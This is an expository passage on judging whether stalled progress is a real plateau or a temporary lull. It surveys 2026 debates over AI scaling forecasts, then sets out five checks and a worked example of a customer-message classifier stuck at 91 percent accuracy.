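The opposite mistake is to treat a flat stretch as the end of progress. Suppose an old method is stuck at 80 percent accuracy while a new one scores 45, 60, 72, 80 and 87 percent in successive years. A chart of the best score each year would show 80, 80, 80, 80 and 87 percent, so for the first four years it would look the same as if the new method didn't exist. Neural networks for speech recognition date from the 1980s, but they didn't produce the best results until about 2010.

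In 2026 the argument was about whether a new source of AI progress would follow when the present one ran out. Ge and colleagues made the sceptical case by modelling AI ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. If the first raises ability tenfold and levels off, and the second then raises it tenfold again, the total grows a hundredfold and can look like one long exponential. In their fit, the base model's curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to do so in June 2026. Progress would then level off unless someone found a third ingredient, which they did not consider guaranteed.

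*METR time horizons now 10x year* gives a more concrete reason to expect a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets. If reinforcement learning takes 1 percent of the budget, spending on it can grow a hundredfold before it takes up the whole budget, but after that it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

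Alexander takes the other side. If nobody understands what drives a trend, Alexander suggests Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The rule assumes that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's lifetime, which gives

chance that it ends within *x* years = x / (A + x),

where *A* is its age. For an AI trend that began in 2019, the chance of an end within two years is 2/9, or 22 percent. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander applies the rule to the wait for new ideas. The transformer is nine years old, so there is a 25 percent chance that something equally important will arrive within three years. Alexander also expects any gap to be short, because AI companies already have the computing power and a stock of untried proposals, and would turn to them as soon as scaling stopped working.

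The rule is a weak guide. Its answer depends on the start date chosen for the trend. Dating it from the first reasoning models of 2024 instead of from 2019 raises the chance that it ends within two years from 22 to about 50 percent. The rule applies equally to stalls. In 2010, it would have given the nine-year stall in speech recognition a 10 percent chance of ending within a year. Nobody has shown that the lifetimes of technological trends follow the distribution the rule assumes.

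Alexander's point about untried proposals is stronger, but some critics think the missing ability is harder to add. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader cited an argument that a system that first learns by imitating text can't later keep learning on the job. Another replied that companies have had little reason to try this, since they replace their models every few months.

So far, the evidence from 2026 goes against forecasts of a slowdown. In November, time horizons were still doubling every few months, and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster than before. That loss is the closest measure of the base model, which Ge and colleagues thought was levelling off. These results count against the dates they gave for a slowdown, but don't refute their claim that growth depends on new ideas, because both sides agree that a trend can outlast any one method.

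### Five checks

Sandberg and colleagues' main remedy is to learn about the ceiling from something other than the curve. For example, the size of the population limits how many people an epidemic can infect. For a classifier, five checks provide such evidence.

| Check | Result that suggests a plateau | Result that suggests a lull |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Relabel a sample of the errors. | Most are faulty labels, or cases that nobody could decide from the input. | Most are real mistakes that people avoid with the same input. |
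| 2. Plot error against data or computing on logarithmic axes. | The line flattens, so doubling the data no longer lowers the error. | The line keeps falling, but the data or computing stopped growing. |
| 3. Add new inputs. | The error stays the same. | The error falls. |
| 4. Try a fresh test. | Newer systems still do no better than older ones. | Newer systems pull ahead. |
| 5. Ask whether spending on the method had paused. | Spending kept growing while the score stayed flat. | Spending had stopped or gone elsewhere. |

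Relabelling comes first because wrong labels add a roughly constant amount to every error rate, which flattens the line in the second check even if the classifier is still improving. The reviewers shouldn't know which answer is the label. They should recheck some answers that the test counted as correct, since the ImageNet audits found classifiers repeating wrong labels. They also need the option of calling a case undecidable. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* notes that in very careful speech transcription, 95 percent of the disagreements between transcribers were judgement calls.

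When new inputs fail to improve accuracy, it is hard to tell why. In the Fragile Families Challenge, models with thousands of variables predicted little better than a model with four, but there were also too few families to learn from. An easy precaution before adding inputs to a model is to show people the extra information and see whether it helps them decide.

A new test can change the measured rate of progress as well as the measured level of performance. When METR revised its tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimated doubling time for time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Other kinds of work may show less progress. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts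 in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from inside two companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the tasks that models handled at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

The spending check is the easiest to misread, because a stall can drive funders away and their departure can then prolong the stall. Fortner took DARPA's withdrawal as confirmation that speech recognition was finished, but the withdrawal also made the following years a poor test of what more money could have done.

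### A classifier stuck at 91 percent

Suppose a company uses a classifier to send each customer's message to one of eight departments. The classifier is 91 percent accurate on a test of 5,000 messages, which means 450 errors, and its accuracy has risen only 0.2 percentage points in two years.

**Relabelling.** Two employees reread 150 of the 450 errors. They find 50 wrong labels where the classifier was right, 40 messages that nobody could place (such as "It still doesn't work"), and 60 real mistakes. Scaled up to all 450 errors, that makes 150 wrong labels, 120 undecidable messages and 180 real mistakes, though with a sample this small the number of real mistakes could be anywhere from about 150 to 210. They also recheck 200 answers that counted as correct and find nothing wrong. On the old labels, a classifier that made none of the 180 real mistakes would still have scored only 94.6 percent,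 which suggests a plateau. The company corrects the labels in the whole test, and the classifier's error rate drops from 9 to 6 percent without any change to the program.

**Data.** An engineer retrains the classifier on parts of the training set and scores each version on the corrected test:

| Training messages | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.1% |
| 20,000 | 7.9% |
| 40,000 | 6.8% |
| 80,000 | 6.0% |

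Each doubling removes 12 to 14 percent of the errors, which is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. Because the company has had the same 80,000 messages for two years, this trend suggests a lull. If the undecidable messages, 2.4 percent of the test, set the floor and the rest of the error keeps shrinking at the same rate, another 80,000 messages would bring the error rate to about 5.3 percent.

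**New inputs.** The employees reread the 40 undecidable messages alongside each customer's recent orders and can now classify 30 of them. The engineer adds the orders to the classifier's input and retrains it on the same 80,000 messages. The error rate falls from 6.0 to 4.6 percent, another sign of a lull.

On 5,000 new messages with carefully checked labels, the classifier from before the orders were added scores 93.7 percent, and the version from two years ago scores 93.5 percent. With separate samples of this size, a gap would have to be about one point to distinguish it from chance. Two years of work seem to have barely improved accuracy, which looks like a plateau.

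The company's records show that in those two years it bought no new data and never tried a larger network. One engineer spent a few weeks adjusting settings. The tie on the fresh test therefore reflects the lack of a serious attempt to improve the classifier, and the stall was mostly a lull.

The verdict would be different if the error rates in the table had been 6.2, 6.1, 6.0 and 6.0 percent and the order records had changed nothing. More messages of the same kind would then be a waste of money, and the company would need a different method or people to handle the doubtful messages.
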